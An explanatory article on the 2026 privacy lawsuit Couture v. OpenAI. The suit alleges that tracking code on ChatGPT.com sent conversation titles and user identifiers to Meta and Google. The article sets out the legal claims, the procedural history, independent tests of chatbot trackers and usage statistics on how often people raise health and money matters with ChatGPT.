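# How sensitive are chatbot conversations? The 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT data sent to Meta and Google

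## What does the lawsuit accuse OpenAI of, and where does it stand?

*Couture v. OpenAI Global, LLC* is a privacy lawsuit about ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI chatbot. Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user who lives in San Diego, filed it on 13 May 2026 in the federal court for the Southern District of California. She accuses OpenAI of building tracking code from Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, into the ChatGPT website. She says the code sent both companies the topics of people's conversations with the chatbot, together with details that identify those people. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. No ruling on the allegations was known as of early December 2026.

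Couture's law firm, Bursor & Fisher, opened the case with the 36-page *Class Action Complaint* (2026). Its premise is that people ask ChatGPT about their health, finances and legal problems, and expect the exchange to stay between them and OpenAI. Couture says she expected this too when she asked about her health, her finances and other private matters throughout 2025 and 2026, though the original complaint does not reveal her questions. She also says she used her Facebook and Google accounts in the same browser as ChatGPT. Once someone has logged in to Facebook, their browser holds data that can link their visits to other sites to their Facebook profile.

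Couture asserts those facts about herself from personal knowledge. She asserts everything else, including the technical account of what ChatGPT.com transmitted, "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff has grounds to believe but did not witness. Her grounds are an investigation by her own lawyers.

Couture describes Meta and Google as the eavesdroppers and OpenAI as the company that let them in, but she is suing only OpenAI. The plaintiff in *Noel v. Perplexity AI*, a similar case against an AI search company, sued Meta and Google as well, but dropped the case on 1 May 2026, a month after filing, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026). Suing OpenAI alone means facing one set of opposing lawyers instead of three. It probably also has a disadvantage, because Meta and Google hold the best evidence of what reached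 them and what they did with it, and as outsiders to the case they don't have to answer the complaint.

The accusation covers only the website, ChatGPT.com, and not the phone or desktop apps. It is also not about whether OpenAI trains its models on people's conversations.

Couture's suit is a proposed class action, in which one or a few named plaintiffs represent everyone with the same grievance. This makes it possible to pursue claims that would be too small to bring individually. A judge must first approve the class, a step called class certification that usually comes well into a case. Couture's nationwide class would include everyone whose identifying information and ChatGPT communications went to outside companies because they used the website. Her lawyers estimate that this means millions of people. A California subclass would include California residents who used the site while in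 the state.

Both definitions assume the disputed fact. Someone whose browser blocked the tracking code would not belong to the class, and separating such people from class members could be difficult at certification. Couture's lawyers already say that class members can be identified from the records of OpenAI, Meta and Google.

### What a tracking pixel does

A tracking pixel is code from an outside company that a website's owner adds to its pages. It is named after an older version of the technique, which used an invisible image one pixel across. The Meta Pixel, which Couture's lawyers call the Facebook Pixel, is a short program. When someone opens a page, the browser requests it from the website's server. If the site uses the pixel, the page arrives with Meta's instructions as well as the site's own. Meta's instructions make the browser send a second message to Meta's servers at almost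 the same time, without the visitor seeing it. By default, Bursor & Fisher write, Meta's tools capture the page's address and metadata, which is information describing the page. The owner can also have the pixel report other events, such as purchases or actions the owner defines.

The browser sends cookies along with the message. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a browser to recognise it later. If the visitor has logged in to Facebook in that browser, one of Meta's cookies contains their Facebook ID, a number that belongs to a single account. Meta can therefore work out which of its users opened a page on another company's website.

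Website owners install the pixel mainly to make their advertising more effective. If a furniture shop buys ads on Facebook, the pixel helps it learn which ads led to sales. The shop can also have Meta show its ads to people who have already visited the site (a Custom Audience, in Meta's terms) or to strangers who resemble them (a Lookalike Audience). Meta learns what people do away from Facebook and can use that information to sell targeted ads to other companies too.

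Google Analytics gives a website's owner reports on how visitors arrived, which pages they spend time on and what they buy. It masks their full IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. But owners can link it to Google's advertising products. A feature called Google signals also connects the data to the accounts of visitors who are signed in to Google, so someone who looked at a site on a phone may later see an ad for it on a laptop.

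Couture's lawyers call these tools wiretaps. OpenAI's lawyers responded in August that she was misdescribing widely used analytics and marketing technology as eavesdropping equipment, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss amended US claims over alleged wiretapping* (2026). The tools are common, but how much they reveal can depend on the site. A page title on the furniture shop's website reveals an interest in sofas, while Couture alleges that a page title on ChatGPT revealed the subject of a conversation.

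### The four claims

Couture's original complaint contains four claims, or "counts". All of them apply older privacy law, rather than AI statutes, to the tracking code.

- **Federal Wiretap Act.** This law, which the complaint cites as the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, prohibits intentionally intercepting the contents of an electronic communication, and Couture alleges that OpenAI did so, or got Meta and Google to do so, by embedding their code.
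- **CIPA section 631.** The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 prohibits reading a communication in transit without the consent of everyone in it, and also prohibits helping someone else to do so, which is what Couture accuses OpenAI of.
- **CIPA section 632.** This section prohibits using a device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication without everyone's consent, and Couture argues that ChatGPT queries are confidential because users reasonably expect them to go no further than OpenAI.
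- **Invasion of privacy.** Couture combines a claim under the California Constitution with one for intrusion upon seclusion, which people can bring over highly offensive violations of privacy, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Sued For Allegedly Disclosing Queries To Meta, Google* explains.

The Wiretap Act ordinarily does not hold a party liable for intercepting its own communications, and OpenAI was a party to every conversation with ChatGPT. Couture's federal claim therefore relies on the crime-tort exception, which removes that protection when the party intercepts them in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong.

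She brings the two CIPA claims for the California subclass only, but the invasion of privacy claim for the nationwide class. That claim rests on California's constitution and common law, so OpenAI may well contest whether it covers users in other states.

The potential damages depend more on fixed statutory amounts than on any loss users can show. Under CIPA, a plaintiff may claim $5,000 per violation, or three times the actual damages if that is more, and need not have suffered actual damages. As an illustration, a thousand Californians with one proven violation each could claim $5 million, and a million could claim $5 billion. For the alleged federal violations, Couture seeks $10,000, or $100 for each day. Couture also wants a jury trial and an order making OpenAI stop the alleged practice.

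Parts of the complaint appear to come from earlier lawsuits over health care websites. The section 632 claim begins with a stray fragment about California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, a law Couture does not sue under. In the invasion of privacy claim, her lawyers call the intrusion serious because it concerned "patients' private communications", though ChatGPT users are not patients. Two footnotes give December 2023 as the date someone last consulted Meta's help pages, more than two years before Couture sued. Reusing text is common in this kind of litigation and has no bearing on whether the allegations are true. Much of the complaint describes how Meta's and Google's tools work on any website, and only about a dozen of its 132 numbered paragraphs deal with what ChatGPT.com itself allegedly sent.

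### From the first suit to the second motion to dismiss

Another ChatGPT user from California, Saje Lim, had sued OpenAI over the same practice a week earlier, on 5 May 2026. She filed in the Northern District of California, where OpenAI is based. It was one of the first federal suits over the disclosure of what people type into AI chatbots, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Sued Over Sharing of Chatbot Queries With Meta, Google* (2026). Lim sued under the same federal and California laws as Couture and also proposed a nationwide class and a California subclass. The same three Bursor & Fisher lawyers represented her, according to Top Class Actions (2026), a website that follows such cases.

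Lim reportedly withdrew her suit on 13 May, the day Couture filed. The evidence is thin. It comes from *When a user communicated with ChatGPT*, a newsletter post by p4sc4l that was written largely by ChatGPT and cites the court's docket as its source. Top Class Actions described the Lim case on 14 May without mentioning a withdrawal. Still, the report fits the rest of the record, since the same lawyers probably wouldn't want to run two nearly identical class actions in two courts. The withdrawal was reportedly "without prejudice", which would leave Lim free to sue again. If the report is right, the lawyers seem to have moved the same case to a different court with a new plaintiff, though it is unclear why.

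OpenAI did not respond when MediaPost, which covers the advertising industry, asked for comment on Couture's complaint in May. In mid-July, the company filed a motion to dismiss. In such a motion, the defendant argues that the case should end at once because the complaint would not amount to a valid claim even if all its facts were true. The judge therefore generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and neither side has to prove anything yet. OpenAI argued that Couture had consented by accepting its privacy policy, and it asked for a hearing on 5 October, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026).

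OpenAI's lawyers wrote in the motion to dismiss that Couture had agreed to the disclosure of information about her use of ChatGPT, "including her query topics", as quoted in Marketing Edge's *OpenAI seeks dismissal of privacy suit as trust battle intensifies*. A motion to dismiss takes the plaintiff's version as its starting point, so OpenAI can argue that she agreed to the disclosure without conceding that it took place, though a reader could easily take the phrase for a confession.

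The judge in the case, Marilyn Huff, never ruled on that motion because Couture amended her complaint first. Federal procedure lets a plaintiff do this once without the judge's permission, within 21 days of receiving a motion to dismiss, and the new complaint replaces the old one. News of the amended complaint came on 5 August. The central accusation appears unchanged, since MLex's *Amended US claims filed against OpenAI over alleged wiretapping* (2026) describes it in a sentence that repeats the May complaint almost word for word.

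According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026), Couture's amended complaint now cites OpenAI's own publicity. In a January report, OpenAI called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" that 40 million people consult every day, and in a June report it said that 200 million people a month ask the chatbot about money. Couture alleges that OpenAI encourages people to tell ChatGPT things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a close friend. The addition looks like a reply to the July motion. If OpenAI invited people to confide in ChatGPT about health and money, Couture can argue more strongly that users expected privacy, and that a general clause in a privacy policy did not prepare them for what she says happened.

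OpenAI filed its second motion to dismiss on 19 August, a date inferred from MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). The company again relied on consent. It also responded to the new material, arguing that it tells users in its policies that prompts on any subject may go to vendors and service providers, with no exception for health or budgeting.

Huff tentatively set a hearing for 2 November, Shopifreaks reported. By 6 December 2026, no reports of the hearing or a decision had surfaced. This doesn't indicate which side is ahead, since federal judges can cancel a hearing and decide on the written arguments, and may take weeks or months to rule.

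Huff can dismiss all of the claims, some of them, or none. If she dismisses any, she may allow Couture to amend the complaint again. If at least one claim survives, the case would normally move to discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Couture's lawyers could then demand OpenAI's records of how it set up the tracking code and what the code sent, and could subpoena the matching records from Meta and Google.

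## How much of a conversation is said to have reached Meta and Google?

Couture's lawyers, Bursor & Fisher, show only the title of a conversation leaving ChatGPT.com. In places they make broader claims, for instance that OpenAI discloses what users enter "in real time". But the headings of those passages refer to "query topics", and the original complaint gives no example of a full prompt or a ChatGPT answer reaching Meta or Google.

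### From the prompt to the tracking code

The lawyers' one worked example begins with a question about who won the Super Bowl in 2005. ChatGPT gives each new conversation a short title, which also appears in the browser tab, and here it was "Super Bowl 2005 Winner". The lawyers' evidence therefore shows ChatGPT's summary of the question in the tab's title, although they write that the question itself becomes the title.

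The complaint reproduces network traffic from 28 April 2026, about two weeks before Couture sued. According to PPC Land (2026), it shows a browser sending the title "Super Bowl 2005 Winner" to a Facebook address, with cookies from a logged-in Facebook account. The browser also sent the title to Google, in a field labelled "dt", for document title.

*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stony Brook University, examined how tracking code gets such titles. The researchers used a modified browser that logs what a website's scripts read and send. The Meta Pixel searches the page for its title element and copies the text. Google Analytics usually gets the title directly from the browser, and neither tracker needs access to the chatbot itself.

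The team ran this part of the study on nine other chatbots because ChatGPT had removed its trackers by then. Six sent a title or a prompt to an outside company after the user submitted a prompt. All nine did so when the user returned to an earlier conversation, which tracking code counts as a visit to a new page. On some sites, the code sent its first report before the chatbot produced a title.

If ChatGPT.com worked the same way, it could have sent a conversation's title each time someone reopened the conversation, but not always at the moment they asked their question. The timing may matter for Couture's claim under CIPA section 631, which covers reading a communication in transit.

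### Which identifiers went to which company

Couture alleges that three cookies allowed Meta to link a title to a person.

- **c_user** contains the user's Facebook ID in readable form, and the browser sends it while the user is logged in to Facebook.
- **fr** contains an encrypted Facebook ID and an identifier for the browser, and the browser may still send it after the user has recently logged out.
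- **_fbp** identifies the browser, and ChatGPT.com itself sets it, on behalf of Meta's code.

Each cookie can last for 90 days, although c_user disappears when the browser closes unless the user has chosen to stay logged in. Meta could easily have identified someone who was logged in to Facebook. With only _fbp, Meta could recognise a returning browser but might not know whose it was.

The link also depends on the browser. The c_user and fr cookies belong to Facebook's domain, and some browsers restrict cookies from sites other than the one the user is visiting. *Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in Chrome, which lacks the built-in tracking protection of Safari and Firefox. Two people with the same habits could therefore have exposed different amounts of data to Meta, which may complicate the attempt to treat millions of users as one class.

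Google allegedly received different identifiers. Bursor & Fisher write that when someone creates a ChatGPT account or logs in with an email address, Google's code collects a hashed version of that address in a field labelled "em". The browser also sends a cookie called Secure-3PSID, which contains the user's Google profile ID. According to PPC Land, Google also received the address of the conversation's page and a session ID, which groups the activity of a single visit.

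The lawyers attribute all this to Google Analytics, but PPC Land describes the request that carried the Secure-3PSID cookie as a Google Ads "conversion" call. In advertising, a conversion is a purchase or sign-up that follows an ad. If that is right, at least some of the data also went to Google's advertising tools, which would help Couture argue that the purpose went beyond measuring how people use the site.

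### How Google could match a hashed email

Hashing uses a formula to turn an email address into a string of fixed length. With SHA-256, a common formula, test@example.com always becomes the same 64 characters, beginning with 973dfe46. There is no practical way to run the formula backwards. The complaint's claim that Google can "decrypt" the hashed addresses it receives is therefore wrong.

Google can identify the owner of a hashed email address without decrypting it, as long as the person signed up for ChatGPT with an address that Google has on file. Google can hash its own account holders' addresses in the same way and look for a match.

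If Google had never seen an address, its hash would produce no match. The hash could still serve as a lasting label for one person, because the same address produces the same string on every website that uses the formula, as Jazlan and colleagues point out. Google could then tell that the same unnamed person had visited two sites.

The lawyers' mistake therefore only slightly weakens their argument. Bursor & Fisher also quote guidance from the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. The agency warned companies in 2024 not to treat hashed data as anonymous, because hashes "can still be used to identify users".

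The hashed email would add little for someone signed in to Google in the same browser, since the Secure-3PSID cookie already points to their account. It would matter more for ChatGPT users who aren't signed in to Google.

### An illustration with a health question

The example below is invented. It applies Couture's account of the tracking code to a question more private than one about football.

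Suppose a woman is logged in to Facebook and Google in Chrome. She types into ChatGPT: "I'm 34 and found a lump in my left breast on Sunday. My mother had breast cancer at 41. Can I wait until my new insurance starts in March?" ChatGPT titles the conversation "Breast Lump Concerns". If the allegations are accurate, her browser would send roughly the following.

| Data | Recipient | Content in this example |
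|---|---|---|
| Page title | Meta and Google | "Breast Lump Concerns" |
| c_user cookie | Meta | Her Facebook ID |
| fr cookie | Meta | Her encrypted Facebook ID and a browser identifier |
| _fbp cookie | Meta | A browser identifier |
| "em" field | Google | A hash of the email address she uses for ChatGPT, collected at login |
| Secure-3PSID cookie | Google | Her Google profile ID |
| Session ID | Google | A number for this visit |
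| Page address | Google | A web address containing the conversation's identifier |

Meta could conclude that a particular Facebook user had asked about a breast lump and when she asked, and Google could conclude the same about one of its account holders. Neither company would learn from these fields that her mother had cancer or that she was between insurance policies, and neither would see ChatGPT's answer.

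They also couldn't tell whether she was asking about herself, since a medical student or a worried husband might get the same title. But targeted advertising works with probabilities, so a company could still find it useful to know that someone was likely to be worried about cancer.

Only the owner of a ChatGPT conversation can open it from its page address, unless they have chosen to share it, according to LeakyLM, a report by researchers at the IMDEA Networks Institute in Madrid. Google would have a label for an unshared conversation, but could not read it from the address alone.

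### Can a title reveal as much as a prompt?

A title usually contains less detail and may cover only the start of a conversation. PPC Land reports that Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks ChatGPT probably uses a language model to summarise the opening prompt. If so, a conversation that starts with a recipe and turns to a divorce might keep its recipe title.

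Zweifel-Keegan also said he didn't know whether OpenAI instructs the model to leave health information and other sensitive details out of titles. If it does, the titles of private conversations could be much less revealing than the prompts.

A title can also be blunter than the prompt. In another invented example, someone might describe, without using the word "abuse", a partner who reads their messages and controls their money, and ChatGPT might title the conversation "Signs of Domestic Abuse". The title would give an outside company the conclusion without the details behind it.

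Some other chatbots put health topics in their page titles. When Jazlan and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots, Claude, Gemini, Genspark, Kimi and Manus put the prompt, or a keyword such as "pregnancy", into the page title. The researchers don't list ChatGPT among them.

The Super Bowl example supports the claim that tracking code on ChatGPT.com collected conversation titles, and nothing in Couture's account suggests that the code treated medical titles differently from sporting ones. But the example doesn't show how ChatGPT titled conversations about private matters. The traffic is also from a single day, while Couture says she used ChatGPT throughout 2025 and 2026, and the complaint doesn't establish when OpenAI added the code.

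Published accounts of the amended complaint mention no sensitive example. Shopifreaks describes new quotations from OpenAI's publicity about health and money, but these concern what people ask ChatGPT, not what the tracking code sent. Couture could provide some of the missing detail herself, since ChatGPT lists a user's saved conversations by title. She may be reluctant because a public court filing would reveal the topics she wants to keep private, though she could ask the court to seal the exhibit.

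### The Perplexity suit alleged more

The earlier lawsuit *Noel v. Perplexity AI*, also known as *Doe v. Perplexity AI*, alleged much more extensive sharing. The plaintiff alleged on 31 March 2026 that trackers gave Meta and Google "full access to the conversations", according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026). The complaint alleged that the two companies received complete transcripts, even when people used Perplexity's "Incognito" mode.

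The 140-page complaint named more tracking tools than Couture's does, PPC Land reports. One was Meta's Conversions API, which lets a website's own servers send data to Meta. Because the data doesn't pass through the visitor's browser, tracker-blocking extensions can't stop it, and researchers who record browser traffic can't see it.

LeakyLM found that until 3 April, Perplexity's site sent Meta a cookie and the web addresses of conversations. If someone used Perplexity without an account, anyone with the address could open the whole conversation. Meta may therefore have been able to read some conversations even though it wasn't sent their text. The researchers had no evidence that any tracking company read conversations this way.

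No court tested the claim about transcripts before the plaintiff dropped the case on 1 May. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the plaintiff can refile, but PPC Land's timeline of the litigation, which runs to 17 May, lists no new filing.

Some chatbot websites send the text of conversations to other companies. Jazlan and colleagues found that Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the user's exact prompt and parts of the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay what a visitor saw. Bekos and colleagues tested 42 chatbots and found that nine sent full prompts to outside companies and 21 sent titles. Some of the health chatbots passed on a prompt about feeling anxious and having trouble sleeping. In that study, ChatGPT sent titles but not prompts.

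### What independent tests of ChatGPT found

Three research groups published tests of ChatGPT's website in 2026, and their results only partly agree.

Jazlan and colleagues, whose study appeared in April, found the least sharing of conversation data. After they entered the pregnancy test prompt, an outside company received an identifier for the conversation but none of the words from the prompt. This may be because they stopped recording once ChatGPT had finished its answer. Bekos and colleagues argue that tests with a single prompt can miss conversation titles, which a chatbot may generate too late to be included in the first round of tracking messages.

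LeakyLM supports Couture's allegation about Google. The researchers saw Google Analytics receive the conversation's title and address, with the title in the same "dt" field that appears in the complaint. This happened only to logged-in users on the free plan, whether they accepted or rejected cookies. If that pattern held throughout the period, many paying subscribers might fall outside Couture's class.

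The same team saw no Meta tracker running on ChatGPT, although the site's security settings allowed connections to Facebook, TikTok and other advertising companies. The researchers suggest that whether a tracker runs could depend on the user's country or account type, or on an OpenAI experiment.

IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) announced the findings on 6 May, a week before Couture sued. In *LeakyLM*, a critique with the same name as the report, the blogger ndurner objected that the report's framing was more dramatic than its best evidence. ndurner argued that an address could give a tracking company access to a conversation's content only in cases involving Grok and some versions of Perplexity. The objection is fair for transcripts but has less force against Couture's case, which depends on titles.

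Tests by Bekos and colleagues support the allegation about Meta. They used ChatGPT from the eastern United States between 6 and 20 May, accepted its cookies, and asked about the weather and about finding a dentist. They found that Meta received conversation titles and Google received the account's email address. They did not find that Google received the titles.

Together, the tests make it likely that ChatGPT.com sent conversation titles to both companies at some point in spring 2026, and email addresses to Google. They provide less support for the claim that a single company could link a title to a named person. According to PPC Land, the complaint shows Google receiving a hashed email address alongside a title, but the Stony Brook researchers found that the two went to different companies.

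That result doesn't rule out the link Couture alleges between titles and Facebook accounts. The Stony Brook team began each session with a clean browser and looked for email addresses as a sign that data identified the user. A browser that has never logged in to Facebook has no c_user cookie to send. None of the three groups reported testing ChatGPT the way Couture says she used it, with Facebook and Google accounts active in the same browser.

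The Stony Brook study also relied on few sessions per chatbot, a weakness its reviewers pointed out. All three groups could see only what left the browser, so tests like theirs can't confirm Couture's allegation that Meta and Google immediately processed the titles and added them to their ad-targeting data.

People who used ChatGPT's temporary chats may have exposed less. Jazlan and colleagues found that private modes, including ChatGPT's, sent neither content nor identity to outside companies. LeakyLM warns users in its general advice that private modes made no difference, but its detailed ChatGPT results don't report temporary chats separately.

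Bekos and colleagues report that OpenAI has since removed the trackers that collected ChatGPT conversation titles. They confirmed this before submitting their paper but don't give OpenAI's reasons. OpenAI could have been responding to the lawsuits, the research or neither. With the trackers gone, researchers can no longer repeat the tests on the live site, and the best evidence of what ChatGPT sent in 2025 and early 2026 is probably in the companies' own records.

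## Do people tell ChatGPT private things as often as the lawsuit says?

When Couture first sued, her lawyers at Bursor & Fisher gave no figure for how often people confide in ChatGPT. They wrote in the May complaint that users ask about their finances, health and legal issues, and that people "increasingly rely" on the chatbot for advice on their most personal problems. This holds up well for health and money as a claim about how many people do it. Only a small share of messages concern such things, but ChatGPT has so many users that they can still come from millions of people.

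### The evidence in the two complaints

The May complaint's only source on this point is a February 2023 blog post by Cyberhaven, a company that sells software for preventing data leaks. The lawyers quote Cyberhaven's estimate that the average company leaks confidential material to ChatGPT hundreds of times a week. Cyberhaven was counting employees who pasted in their employers' data, three months after ChatGPT's launch, which has little to do with someone asking about a diagnosis or a debt. The lawyers then write that "the same is true of individuals" without citing a source. They also misprint the post's title in their footnote, giving the confidential share of the data that employees paste into ChatGPT as 1% instead of 11%.

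The May complaint doesn't mention mental health, and neither do published accounts of the amended one, which is a little surprising because few subjects are more private. Legal problems hardly come up either. The lawyers name them at the start, but Couture says her own questions were about health, finances and other private matters.

The amended complaint, as Shopifreaks describes it, has better evidence. It cites OpenAI's figures that 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health and 200 million a month use it for money matters. These figures are about individuals and come from the company Couture is suing, but they measure different things, and OpenAI explains little about how it arrived at them. Whether they weaken OpenAI's argument that she consented is a separate question.

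### Forty million people a day

The health figure comes from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), a January report that mixes usage data with customer stories and proposals for changing US health policy. OpenAI gives three worldwide figures:

- More than 5% of all ChatGPT messages are about healthcare.
- One in four of its more than 800 million regular users sends a prompt about healthcare each week.
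- More than 40 million people do so every day.

The subtitle of OpenAI's report refers to Americans, which has caused some confusion. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* presented the worldwide figure as a national one. OpenAI's report gives no equivalent daily figure for the United States, where everyone in Couture's proposed class lives.

"Every day" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the same 40 million people ask about health seven days a week, or that about 40 million people ask on a typical day. The second reading seems more likely. A quarter of 800 million is 200 million people a week. Forty million people a day adds up to 280 million over seven days, so those 200 million people would each ask about health on an average of 1.4 days a week. That seems plausible if people ask when something hurts or a bill arrives.

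OpenAI says that it used "anonymized ChatGPT message data". According to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), it also used a survey of ChatGPT users conducted with an AI tool called Knit. But OpenAI doesn't define healthcare, so a question about the protein in an egg might count. It also doesn't give the size of its sample or explain how it sorted the messages. Some of the messages presumably come from nurses, medical students and billing staff, since OpenAI's report has a chapter on professionals who use AI at work. Between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week concern health insurance, and a request to compare two plans may reveal almost nothing about the sender.

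Other users give ChatGPT detailed medical information. In one of OpenAI's customer stories, Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease, used it to fight an insurance denial, and then to summarise notes from his medical appointments, follow his lab results and check his medication list. Another user, Ayrin Santoso, entered the symptoms of her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost her vision. OpenAI chose these stories to show ChatGPT at its best, so they are weak evidence of what the typical user shares. But they show that OpenAI knew people were giving its chatbot the kind of detail found in a medical file, sometimes about relatives who had no say in it.

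EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* covers another lawsuit, in which a man alleges that flawed advice from ChatGPT delayed his treatment for a nearly fatal blood clot in the lung. He had described his symptoms to it over several conversations, and even told it that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital.

### Two hundred million people a month

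The figure for personal finance appears in OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), a product announcement from 15 May, two days after Couture sued. OpenAI updated the page on 25 June, which may be why Shopifreaks refers to a June report. OpenAI writes that more than 200 million people a month come to ChatGPT for budgeting, questions about investments, planning for future goals "and more". It doesn't explain in the announcement how it counted them.

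As many people ask about money in a month as ask about health in a single week, 200 million. A monthly count includes more people who ask only occasionally, so money is probably the less common subject. OpenAI had passed a billion active users by July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*. As a rough estimate, then, at most about a fifth of users would ask about money in a month.

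The number in OpenAI's announcement presumably includes both people who ask what an index fund is and people who list their debts. The rest of the announcement is more useful to Couture. OpenAI invites subscribers to connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT, which can then see their balances, transactions and liabilities, and suggests telling it about other matters, such as a loan from their parents. OpenAI also says that "your financial data is sensitive". But the feature didn't exist when Couture filed her first complaint, so it isn't evidence of what people told ChatGPT in 2025. Nobody has alleged that Meta or Google received data from the connected accounts.

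Neither publication has a figure for legal questions, the third subject in the May complaint.

### What most people use ChatGPT for

The most detailed research is *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US network of economists. OpenAI economists wrote it with David Deming of Harvard. The full analysis covers 1.5 million conversations (OpenAI, *How people are using ChatGPT*). The breakdown by topic uses a random sample of about a million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025 (Sherwood News, *Here's how people are actually using ChatGPT*). Software sorted the messages into categories so that the researchers didn't have to read them.

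Most ChatGPT messages fell into three broad categories: practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%), according to a chart in *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. More private subjects were much less common. In the working paper, health, fitness, beauty and self-care together account for 5.7% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. Sherwood News concluded that people use ChatGPT mainly to get work done and figure things out, and seldom for deep conversations.

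A much larger share of messages has nothing to do with work. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports that this share rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a later OpenAI analysis of 100,000 conversations, in which the share of work messages continued to fall steadily until December 2025. Axios adds that this could help OpenAI's new advertising business. Personal use gives advertisers more information to use, which is part of what makes Couture's allegations commercially plausible.

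But non-work messages aren't necessarily private. They include questions about recipes, homework and holiday plans, as well as the Super Bowl question in Couture's complaint.

The study may also undercount private conversations. Its sample left out minors, anyone who used ChatGPT without logging in, and people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train its models on their messages. People who opt out may well discuss private things more often than other users do.

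### How a small share of messages becomes millions of people

Couture can truthfully say that a quarter of users bring up healthcare in any given week, even though about 95% of messages have nothing to do with it, as OpenAI could point out. A rough calculation shows how both figures can be right.

ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That is about 25 messages per person per week. A hundred average users would therefore send 2,500 messages, of which 5%, or 125, would be about healthcare. If 25 of the hundred sent them, each would have sent five. The other 75 would have sent none that week, though some of them would ask about their health the next week or the week after. (The message and health figures are about six months apart,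 so this is only an approximation.)

Probably well over a quarter of users ask about their health at least once over a year. People also do more with ChatGPT the longer they have it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) tracked a sample of new accounts and found that after six months, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. This gives some support to the lawyers' claim that people "increasingly rely" on ChatGPT, although OpenAI didn't measure whether the new tasks were more intimate.

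OpenAI's figures on mental distress show the same gap between messages and people. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. The company also estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

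OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. If its software wrongly flagged one harmless user in a thousand, that would add 800,000 people to the total. The figures also cover only emergencies, so they leave out the far more common case of someone who writes about loneliness or a failing marriage without being in danger.

For *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used software to search about 4.5 million conversations for those in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic role-play for emotional reasons. These made up 2.9% of the total, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Claude had fewer users than ChatGPT, and they leaned towards programming, so the share on ChatGPT could differ. Still, the result is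 close to the 1.9% of ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection, although that figure counts messages rather than conversations.

The table sets out what is known about ChatGPT. The numbers of people for the last two rows assume 800 million weekly users.

| Subject | Share of messages | Share of users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Over 5% | 25% a week | 200 million a week, 40 million a day |
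| Money | No figure | No figure | 200 million a month |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | No figure | No figure |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.05% | 0.15% a week | 1.2 million a week |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 0.07% a week | 560,000 a week |

These numbers cover the whole world and, as far as OpenAI explains, every way of using ChatGPT, including the phone apps, so they don't measure the size of Couture's class. Millions of Americans could still have asked about their health on the website in a browser that ran the tracking code, but the number would be far below 200 million.

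### A private topic and a private fact

All of this research counts topics, which are an imperfect guide to what people reveal. A student's question about how chemotherapy works would be counted under health, though it reveals nothing private. Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a letter to their landlord may explain in it that they have lost their job, but the software would probably classify the request as writing.

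In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues looked for such cases in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish what they typed. Personal details turned up in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. The researchers also found users discussing their sexual preferences and drug use in detail, even though they had agreed to publication. People who volunteer their conversations may not be typical, and the data is now a few years old. But the study suggests that counting only health and relationship messages misses a lot of private information.

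For Couture's case, though, a conversation's topic may matter more than its details. The independent tests of ChatGPT's website found that it sent out conversation titles, but not full prompts. Meta would not have learned about the lost job from a title like "Letter to Landlord". The private facts that people mention during ordinary tasks, which make chatbot conversations so revealing as a whole, are therefore the least likely to have reached an outside company this way.

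### Do people tell a chatbot more than a search engine?

People were typing their worries into search engines long before ChatGPT existed. David Feinberg, then head of Google's health division, said in 2019 that about 7% of Google searches were related to health, slightly more than the share OpenAI reports for ChatGPT. The two companies may define health differently, but these figures don't suggest that people ask chatbots about health unusually often. Bursor & Fisher also compare ChatGPT to Google, writing that millions of people use ChatGPT to get answers the way they are used to searching Google.

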